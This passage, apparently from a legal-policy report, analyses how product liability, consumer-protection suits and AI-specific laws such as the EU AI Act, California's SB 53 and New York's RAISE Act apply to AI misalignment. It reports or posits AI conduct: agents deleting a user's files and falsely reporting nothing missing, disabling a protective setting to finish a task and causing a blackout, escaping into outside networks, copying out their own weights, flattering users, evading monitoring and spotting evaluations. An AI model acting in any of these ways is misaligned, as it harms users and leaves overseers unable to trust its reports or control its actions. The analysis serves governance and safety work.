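The leading suits are in Florida and California, where the rules are fairly favorable to claimants. Florida's Supreme Court decided in 2015 that claimants do not have to prove an alternative design. In California, a claimant can win by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

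A seller must also warn of dangers that it knew about or could have discovered. Companies give many warnings because they cost little. But under the Restatement, a warning does not excuse a danger that the manufacturer could reasonably have removed by changing the design.

### Service, speech or product

For decades these tests rarely applied to software. The older Restatement, which Florida follows, gives only physical examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Online software looks more like a service, and a service provider is normally liable only for carelessness. Courts also generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. They rejected product liability claims over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing, and over *Dungeons & Dragons* books. A chatbot's developer can raise both objections because the chatbot runs remotely and produces text.

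*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested them. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became deeply attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its founders and Google, which had supplied computing services and later licensed the model.

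The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, dated 21 May, let most of the case continue. The judge held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in its design rather than from the ideas it expressed. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. The judge relied partly on a Florida ruling that the ride-hailing app Lyft was a product, in a suit by someone a Lyft driver had hit.

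The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all the claims. The judge accepted that the developer could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech. The defendants had compared the chatbot to video games without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" express anything, so a better argument might succeed in another case.

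Google also remained in the case. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* highlights Google's possible liability as a component maker. The same theory could apply to a laboratory that rents its model to a start-up.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* treats the order as a change in the law, while Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes it as extending to AI the approach that courts had developed for social media. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks early wins like this one may give claimants "false hope". That caution is justified, because the judge has to assume on a motion to dismiss that the claimant's facts are true, and one trial judge's reading of Florida law does not bind other courts. In January 2026 the parties told the court that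 they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

Most of the defects Garcia alleged were missing safeguards, and the developer had added the human mannerisms on purpose, so neither is misalignment. The judge's distinction between design defects and ideas or expression could even make product liability harder to apply to misalignment, because a misaligned chatbot causes harm through what it writes, which a developer will call ideas and expression. A claimant would have to argue that the training was itself a design choice. The order does not rule out this argument, since the judge reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

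### Raine and the other ChatGPT cases

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August in San Francisco Superior Court for strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that OpenAI already blocked users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm. This allegation suits the risk-utility test well because, if it is true, OpenAI had already built much of the alternative design.

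The Raines also alleged that OpenAI had designed the model to be agreeable and to encourage dependence, so that it validated whatever Adam told it. This allegation comes closer to misalignment. People tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them, and a model trained on those ratings can learn to agree even when agreement is dangerous, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update in late April 2025, saying it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. The update came out after Adam's death, so it shows how sycophancy can arise but not what happened in his conversations.

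Product liability can address some misalignment without requiring courts to identify it as misalignment. Sycophancy is misalignment only if the developer did not want it, and state attorneys general accuse OpenAI of using it deliberately to keep people engaged. If that is true, the model did what the company intended. Under strict liability for defective design, a jury can find a flattering chatbot too dangerous without deciding whether anyone meant it to flatter.

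OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that Adam misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury would have to weigh those arguments against the chatbot's harmful replies, and consider what else in his life may have contributed, before it could find that ChatGPT's design caused his death.

The case is still at an early stage. In January 2026, a judge combined it with a dozen others so that they could share evidence and legal rulings (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In July, lawyers expected the number of suits to reach at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, the judge was still approving the lawyers who would lead the claimants' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability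 cases*, 2026).

Some cases involve a victim who was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and the lawsuits blame ChatGPT in part for both deaths. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April to pause the suit over Soelberg's death while the state court handled the case over Adams's killing. That ruling was purely procedural. The claim over Adams's death matters more for advanced AI because it would test a developer's liability to someone who never used the product. Courts have long allowed foreseeable bystanders, such as people hit by a defective vehicle, to bring such claims.

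### The state attorneys general

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The ten counts include strict liability, negligence and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges a lack of adequate age checks and safety testing, features that encourage compulsive use, and imitation of human emotions. It describes ChatGPT as a "product" in the negligence claim but as an "online service" in the claim about children's data.

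Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states filed separately in their own courts, but share lawyers and use long passages of the same text in their complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it was not. They cite sycophancy, dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and "rogue" agents that acted deceptively or committed computer crimes against their users' intentions. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested its agents.

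The rogue agents are the clearest example of misalignment in any of these suits. But the states are suing under consumer protection law, so they mainly have to show that OpenAI misled the public or treated it unfairly, and do not have to prove a design defect. A deception claim works best against a company that boasts about its safety testing and is harder to bring against one that promised nothing. Florida partly avoids this difficulty by also alleging unfair practices, with penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

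OpenAI told reporters that it had built in protections for children and was reviewing its "misaligned models", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states' allegations may all date from before OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

| Case | What the claimants call dangerous | Is it misalignment? | Stage reached |
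|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | No age checks or content controls; human mannerisms | Mostly missing safeguards | Judge refused to dismiss most claims; then a settlement |
| *Raine* | Agreeable replies; no blocking of self-harm conversations | Partly | Pending with other ChatGPT cases |
| Florida | Compulsive use; feigned emotions; poor testing | Partly | Complaint filed in June 2026 |
| Eight states | False safety claims; sycophancy; rogue agents | Yes, for the rogue agents | Complaints filed in October 2026 |

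None of these cases appears to have produced a ruling that a chatbot was defective, though they may still change how companies behave. Fortune reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and make its platforms safer for children, ending a trial over social media addiction and settling claims by nearly every state. The settlement set no precedent on product defects, but AI companies can see from it what such claims may cost.

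### When nobody knows how to build the safer model

A jury would probably find the agent in case B defective under the consumer expectations test. People who ask an agent to repair a diary program do not expect it to delete the diary and then tell them nothing is missing. The risk-utility test gives the same result, because keeping copies of deleted files is an obvious and cheap alternative design.

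The customer might also argue that the tendency is a manufacturing defect, since the developer never intended it. The customer would then not have to prove that an alternative design existed. But the tendency exists in every copy of the model, so most courts would probably treat it as a matter of design.

Suppose a power company uses the same agent to maintain its control software. The agent disables a protective setting that keeps interrupting its work, causing a blackout that kills 40 people and costs businesses $20 billion. Courts usually require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. A developer whose own tests had shown the agent removing obstacles to its tasks would therefore have a weak argument that nobody could have predicted the blackout.

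The families would then need to show an alternative design. They could not point to a safer model on sale elsewhere, because nobody knows how to train a capable model that reliably lacks such tendencies. But software outside the model could have stopped it from changing protective settings. In *Crashworthy Code* (2019), the law professor Bryan Choi borrowed a similar approach from car cases for ordinary software. Car makers cannot prevent every crash, but they can be liable if a car protects its passengers badly in a crash. By the same reasoning, a developer that cannot prevent misalignment could be liable for failing to limit the damage.

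This works only if some limit is practical. If the agent needed control of those settings to be useful, the developer might have been able to avoid the risk only by not selling it for that job. The Restatement allows a claim without an alternative design only in extreme cases, where a product is very dangerous and has little value, but a frontier agent has a lot of value. In California the families would still have a chance, because the developer would have to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

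A claim can fail on causation even when a precaution would have helped, because plaintiffs must show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the accident. If extra training would have reduced such failures by 90%, there is roughly a 90% chance that it would have prevented the accident, which is enough. Training that would have reduced failures by 30% does not meet this test, even though it would save many lives over many accidents. This is a serious difficulty for AI safety, where many of the available precautions may be only partly effective.

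Most of the $20 billion would probably also go uncompensated. The economic loss rule generally bars product liability claims for purely financial losses, which are the only losses most businesses suffer in a blackout.

### Damages for a disaster that has not happened

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts address the judgment-proof problem by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that came close to a catastrophe. These damages would make the developer pay for the risk it had taken. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, but Weil would drop that requirement.

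Suppose a developer has $50 billion, and its model has a dangerous tendency with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The developer could not pay $950 billion of that, so it imposes an expected uncompensated loss of $950 million on other people. The same tendency also has a one in ten chance of causing an ordinary accident that costs $100 million. If a court added $9.5 billion in punitive damages in the smaller case, the developer's expected liability would rise by the missing $950 million, which would give it a financial reason to fix the tendency before a catastrophe.

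The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the chance of the catastrophe were one in 100,000, the right award would be $95 million, a hundred times smaller. Opposing experts could easily disagree by that much. The remedy also depends on a smaller accident happening first, and it gives developers a strong reason to hide one.

The Constitution is another obstacle. In 2003 the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and the award in this example is 95 times the compensation. The Court has sometimes considered the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused, which helps Weil. But in 2007 it ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and nearly all the potential victims of a catastrophe would be outside it.

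Weil also wants courts to treat the training and deployment of some advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. The main advantage over negligence is that strict liability gives a developer a reason to delay releasing a model when no adequate precaution exists. In a negligence case, lawyers usually argue about a specific missing precaution, and a court will seldom find that a whole industry was careless to sell its product.

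One objection to strict liability is that negligence law already poses a serious threat to developers. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, 2024) concludes that developers that neglect precautions face substantial legal risk, though it finds considerable uncertainty about how courts would apply the law. Negligence law also rewards a company for adopting the best known safety practices, whereas under strict liability the company pays for harm even if it did everything right. Another objection is that developers receive only part of the benefit that AI brings to society, so making them pay for all the harm could discourage useful models. This is a good argument for subsidising useful research, but a weaker one for denying victims compensation.

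Strict liability still seems the better rule for misalignment, because courts cannot yet say what adequate care would be. The case for very large punitive damages is weaker, since judges would be setting awards of billions of dollars with almost no evidence about the most important number.

### Congress and the federal agencies

The AI LEAD Act would settle whether AI systems are products by classifying them as such, and it would create a federal right to sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. As introduced, it also counts financial loss as harm, which would help a company that lost its files. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it, and Durbin is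 retiring.

Some Republicans in Congress have instead proposed a moratorium on state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose one. A moratorium might also limit lawsuits like *Garcia*, depending on its wording.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission is the closest American equivalent of the EU's market surveillance authorities. It can order recalls, and companies must promptly report products that may create a substantial hazard. But its powers cover "any article" made for consumers to use, and as with the EU's "any item", it is unclear whether that includes software on its own. Software in a heater or a toy can make the whole product hazardous, but a standalone chatbot is much less likely to qualify as an article. Even if it did, deleting a user's files would not count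 as an injury.

The Federal Trade Commission has a better claim to jurisdiction, because the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices covers services as well as goods. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. This could describe an AI agent that destroys data and conceals the loss. In September 2025 the Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. The Commission generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can fine one that violates an earlier order. Neither agency approves AI models before release.

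### The test cases

In case A, the attacker's crime would not necessarily protect the seller from liability, because planted instructions are a foreseeable danger of such an agent. But the customer would have trouble recovering under product liability law, because stolen passwords usually cause financial harm, which the economic loss rule leaves to contract law.

In case B, the teacher who took a second dose of heart medicine could claim the hospital costs and compensation for pain and suffering. A claim for the lost files is less certain, because courts disagree about whether data counts as property that can be damaged. A company can bring a product claim in the United States, which it cannot do under the EU directive, but it faces the same uncertainty about data, and its contract may limit what the seller owes. The teacher and the company could both demand the agent's logs before trial,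 so the false report would not keep them from learning what happened.

In case C, strict product liability would probably fail because the laboratory never sold or distributed the model. The organisations the model entered could sue for negligence, for example if the laboratory had left open a network connection that the task did not need. An attorney general might also claim public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with the rights of the public), which does not require a sale. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that California made this claim in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over agents that acted without "proper safeguards".

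## What do AI-specific rules add, and are they needed?

None of the general laws expressly requires a company to consider whether people could lose control of its AI. The EU's AI Act does require this for the most capable models, and California and New York have passed laws on similar risks. These rules concern the model itself, so they apply whether customers download it, use it in a browser or call it from their own software. But they offer victims almost nothing, and it is unclear how far the AI Act covers a model that its developer never releases.

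### The models that carry extra duties

The AI Act's basic category is the general-purpose AI model, which can perform many tasks and which companies can build into many products. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the category normally includes any model that took more than 10²³ calculations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these models.

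The extra duties apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model is in this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a hundred times the lower figure, though the developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model to the category, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. A developer must notify the Commission of such a model while still developing it. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-source models are not exempt from the extra duties.

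The Act's definition of systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, covers only risks specific to these models' high-impact capabilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". A model's tendency to delete files might qualify if the model runs inside thousands of companies' agents, but the loss of one customer's files would not.

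This definition fits loss of control much better than the GPSR does, because it covers harm to society as well as to the product's buyer. Recital 110 of the Act mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", along with models that copy themselves or train other models. Lawmakers therefore had misalignment in mind when they wrote the Act, which they probably did not when they wrote the CRA or NIS2.

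### What their developers must do

Article 53, as amended (European Commission, *Article 53*), requires the developer of any general-purpose model to document how it trained and tested the model, and to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. This helps the start-up that rents a model for its coding agent, because the CRA makes the start-up assess the model without requiring the laboratory to tell it anything. The laboratory can still protect its trade secrets.

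Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. The text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55* requires them to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

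The Act leaves most of the detail to the *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment, deception and a model's resistance to having its goals changed among the possible causes.

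Suppose a laboratory is training a new coding model. Under the Code, it first works out how people could lose control of the model. It then tests the model for relevant abilities, such as evading human oversight, and tendencies, such as departing from what users intend. It compares the results with risk levels it defined in advance, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or stop.

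Before release, the laboratory sends the AI Office a report on the model. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) points out that this report must cover any use of the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The laboratory must normally also have independent outsiders evaluate the model.

The Code's security rules also cover how to treat a model that misuses its access, which is awkward to address under NIS2. Under these rules, developers should protect against insider threats, expressly including models that copy out their own weights or sabotage the developer's work. A security team following the Code would therefore plan for a model that tries to get around its controls.

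The main weakness is that the laboratory itself decides which results would make the risk unacceptable, although the AI Office can challenge that decision. The laboratory also has to measure misalignment with tests that a capable model may recognise as tests. The Code at least requires it to write down which results would be unacceptable before it sees any, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

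Signing the code is voluntary. Most leading Western developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show the Commission that they meet them by other adequate means. Signing gives limited protection. According to Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, codes do not create a presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard would, but nobody has yet written one for these models.

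### Serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't require an attacker, so it avoids the CRA's problem with "malicious actors". But it does require actual harm. A model that tries to disable its monitoring and fails has not caused a serious incident, just as a contained escape is only a near miss under NIS2. The definition also refers to AI systems, while Article 55 concerns models, so a developer could dispute whether a fault lay in its model or in the agent another company built around it.

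Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The Code sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The five-day category includes cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights. Neither appears in the statutory definition, so a company that has not signed the Code could claim that a break-in without serious damage is not reportable.

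MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* describes a Commission form for reporting such incidents. Makers of high-risk AI systems have a separate reporting duty under Article 73. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance covers that duty but not incidents under Article 55.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office's first formal requests for information covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

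The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets these evaluators demand the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. They can also require the developer to switch off logging that would show what they are testing. A company that could watch the tests might adjust the model to pass them. The CRA gives national authorities no such explicit power.

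The European Commission's *Article 93* says the Commission can request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists failure to comply with such requests among the grounds for a fine.

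If the Commission finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. This power is in the implementing regulation, but the Act's own articles on general-purpose models do not expressly mention it. A developer facing such an order would probably argue that the Commission had given itself this power without lawmakers' approval.

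Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Unlike under the CRA, the same limit applies to withholding information and to supplying misleading information.

The 2026 amendments extended the AI Office's role from models to many of the systems built on them. When one company or corporate group develops both an AI agent and the model it runs on, the AI Office is now the only authority that enforces the AI Act against the agent's provider, with exceptions such as AI in toys and other products under listed EU safety laws. For these systems, it can inspect business premises in the EU, make a company's promises legally binding and charge the company for enforcement costs. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which is about €2.7 million a day for a company with an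 annual turnover of €20 billion.

These system-level powers are useful only to the extent that there are duties to enforce, and the AI Act sets few for an ordinary coding agent because it is not high-risk. The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules, to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms.

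### Internal use and the research exemption

Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. If a developer releases a model, its duties also cover the period of internal use before release. Article 55 covers risks from development, and the Code requires assessment throughout the model's life, so a developer that first looked for dangerous tendencies on the day of release would already be in breach.

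A model used only inside a laboratory is harder to bring under the Act, because the duties for models generally depend on placing them on the market. Pistillo argues that the Act covers many internal models anyway. Laboratories usually build a model into a system with tools and permissions, such as an internal coding agent. The Act treats a company as putting a system into service when it supplies the system "for own use in the Union", and under recital 97 a model inside such a system counts as placed on the market.

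Recital 97 makes an exception for some purely internal uses, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. On this reading, a laboratory in Paris whose staff work with an unreleased frontier model every day must meet all the obligations in Article 55.

A laboratory would answer that a recital can help interpret an article but cannot extend it, and that Article 2 uses "putting into service" only for systems, not models. A Californian laboratory that runs the agent only in California has the easier answer that it has not put anything into service in the EU.

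Two exemptions for research complicate matters further. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments left both unchanged:

- Article 2(6) exempts an AI system or model if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which a company built it and uses it.
- Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. This does not extend to testing in real-world conditions.

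The exemption in Article 2(6) is narrow because scientific research must be the "sole" purpose. A laboratory that develops a general model to sell, or to improve the models it sells, has more than a scientific purpose. Recital 25, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, treats product-oriented research separately and exempts it only until release or first use.

The Act does not define scientific research, so lawyers look to other EU laws. Pistillo compares the EU's chemicals regulation, which also separates scientific from product-oriented research. That regulation limits scientific research to work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, a definition that would poorly fit a model running out of control on other people's computers. By contrast, the recitals of the EU's data protection regulation interpret scientific research broadly, including technological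 development and privately funded work.

Article 2(8) helps a laboratory more, because if a model escapes during a test before anyone has used it for ordinary work, the laboratory can argue that the Act did not yet apply. The exception for real-world testing probably doesn't change this, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and an escape is an accident. But if staff were already using the model to write the company's software, the laboratory had arguably put it into service, and Article 2(8) would no longer protect it.

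Whether the Act applies may depend on whether staff were testing a model or using it for their work. Laboratories often do both with the same model on the same day. The AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic may show how it distinguishes the two. It would be better for lawmakers to settle this, since the danger to outsiders is the same either way.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, explicitly addresses internal use. Since 1 January 2026, it has applied to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties fall on large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

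A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and must follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from "internal use", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its internal-use assessments, normally every three months.

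Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This comes close to a legal definition of dangerous misalignment, and developers must report it even if nobody was hurt. The CRA and NIS2 require a report of such conduct only if it also harms data or services.

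The law does little to enforce this definition. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year. No official can use the law to order a developer to stop using a model. The law mainly makes developers keep promises they wrote themselves, though it also protects employees who report dangers and lets them sue if their employer retaliates.

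New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than California's SB 53. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. If Congress passed a moratorium on state AI laws, it could override both laws.

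### The rules side by side

The entries for the AI Act cover only models with systemic risk. Where a fine has two limits, the higher one applies, and percentages are of worldwide turnover.

| Law | Trigger | Timing | Enforcer | Reporting deadline | Power to stop | Maximum penalty | Private claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | A highly capable general-purpose model on the EU market | From development onwards | AI Office | No fixed limit; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | €15 million or 3% | None |
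| SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ calculations | Before release and during internal use | California attorney general | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | None | $1 million per violation | Whistleblowers only |
| RAISE Act | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53, from 2027 | New York attorney general | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| CRA | A digital product supplied in the EU | Before sale and during support | National market surveillance authorities | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Correct, withdraw or recall the product | €15 million or 2.5% | None of its own |
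| NIS2 | An organisation's sector and size | Throughout its operations | National cybersecurity authorities | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Binding instructions on its systems | Set nationally; at least €10 million or 2% for essential entities | None of its own |
| GPSR | A product that consumers are likely to use | Before and after sale | National market surveillance authorities | Without undue delay after an accident | Withdraw or recall the product | Set nationally | Repair, replacement or refund after a recall |
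| PLD | Damage from a defective product | After harm | Courts | None | None | No fine; full compensation | Yes, for natural persons |

No law in the table can both stop a dangerous model and compensate the people it has harmed. A victim who wants both needs an authority to act under one law and a court to act under another, and the court may need evidence that only the authority has.

### The case for relying on general law

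Supporters of general law argue that technology-specific rules become outdated. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has repeatedly declined to write AI-specific rules because, as Shelby describes its position, detailed regulation is poorly suited to a technology that changes within months. The regulator relies instead on existing duties, such as treating consumers well and keeping services running.

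The AI Act's thresholds support this argument. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, writes that lawmakers in Europe and the United States relied on the amount of computing used in training because it had long predicted how capable a model would be. Developers have since found other ways to improve models, such as letting them reason for longer before answering. Much of that computing happens after training, so a very capable model could fall below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. Caputo also thinks the word "model" is becoming a problem as agents and other systems become important sources of risk.

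The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, so the problem is manageable while only a few companies are at the frontier, but it would become serious if there were dozens. A general rule that products must be safe has no threshold to go out of date. However, Shelby points out that each company has to work out for itself what a general rule requires of its AI. A bank may manage that for a credit-scoring model, but there is much less established practice to work from for loss of control.

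Courts and authorities also have decades of experience applying general laws, whereas the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months. British and EU rules on keeping financial services running already apply to AI, while the AI Act's high-risk rules are at least a year away. But experience with toys and electrical goods does not help an inspector evaluate a frontier model. The standards for the CRA's design requirements are not ready either, so delay is a problem for new technical rules in general.

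A better argument against AI-specific rules is that they duplicate other law. Nannini and colleagues list eight sets of EU rules, besides the AI Act, that the provider of an AI agent may have to follow. Lawmakers have tried to reduce the overlap. Under Article 12 of the CRA, meeting that law's security requirements can also count as meeting the AI Act's, and the 2026 amendments let the Commission exempt high-risk products from parts of the AI Act where other safety law gives equal protection. This is sensible for a medical device that contains AI, but it does little for a frontier model, because no other product law has an equivalent of the duty to assess loss of control.

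### The case for rules of its own

Product law usually requires a product to be safe for its intended purpose at the time of sale. An inspector can test a lift against this standard because its purpose is to carry people up and down, and that will not change after the sale. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and its behaviour depends on what users ask and which tools they connect. An agent that uses one of 20 tools at each step can follow 3.2 million different sequences in a five-step task, even without counting the different ways it could use each tool. Nobody can test more than a small fraction of these before sale.

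According to Nannini and colleagues, earlier legal scholarship established that the AI Act itself handles this problem poorly because it assumes separate technical products, stable risks and companies with fixed roles. The criticism is fair for the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which use the same mechanisms as the law on lifts and toys, from the stated intended purpose to the CE marking. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that, under the Commission's original proposal, standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would write the real rules and providers would mostly check their own compliance.

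Product-safety methods are arguably more flexible than critics suggest. The AI Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes a system's interaction with other AI systems, and providers of high-risk systems must keep managing risks after sale. Nannini and colleagues think the existing requirements can largely accommodate agents if the provider starts by listing every action the agent can take, every system it connects to and everyone it can affect. But they conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. That may be the right result, because there is a good case for keeping a recruitment agent off the market if the company cannot tell how its behaviour has changed.

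A better reply is that the chapter on general-purpose models mostly abandons the product-law method being criticized. It applies based on what a model can do, regardless of the developer's intended use. It requires no certificate or CE marking, and its duties continue for as long as the developer offers the model. Like product law, it still relies heavily on the company's own assessment, but the AI Office can check that assessment with full access to the model, a power inspectors have rarely needed for ordinary consumer products.

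Recital 37 of the 2026 amendments lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the AI-specific risks that the high-risk rules address, and says that those rules complement product law without duplicating it. Because this statement comes from the lawmakers behind the AI Act, it is weak evidence that the rules work, but it does suggest that they did not expect ordinary product law to deal with such behaviour.

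For misalignment, the case for AI-specific rules is stronger than the case against them. It supports duties on the few companies that train frontier models, above all to test the models for dangerous tendencies, report any they find and control internal use. Supporters sometimes want more, but the case does not show that every chatbot or warehouse robot needs a separate AI regime on top of existing safety law.

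AI-specific rules would also work better alongside general ones. Shelby warns that many companies depend on a few model suppliers and have no rehearsed way to continue without them. If hospitals and banks cannot switch models, the AI Office will hesitate to order a dangerous one off the market. General rules requiring those organisations to plan for losing a supplier would therefore make it easier for the AI Office to use that power.

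### The test cases

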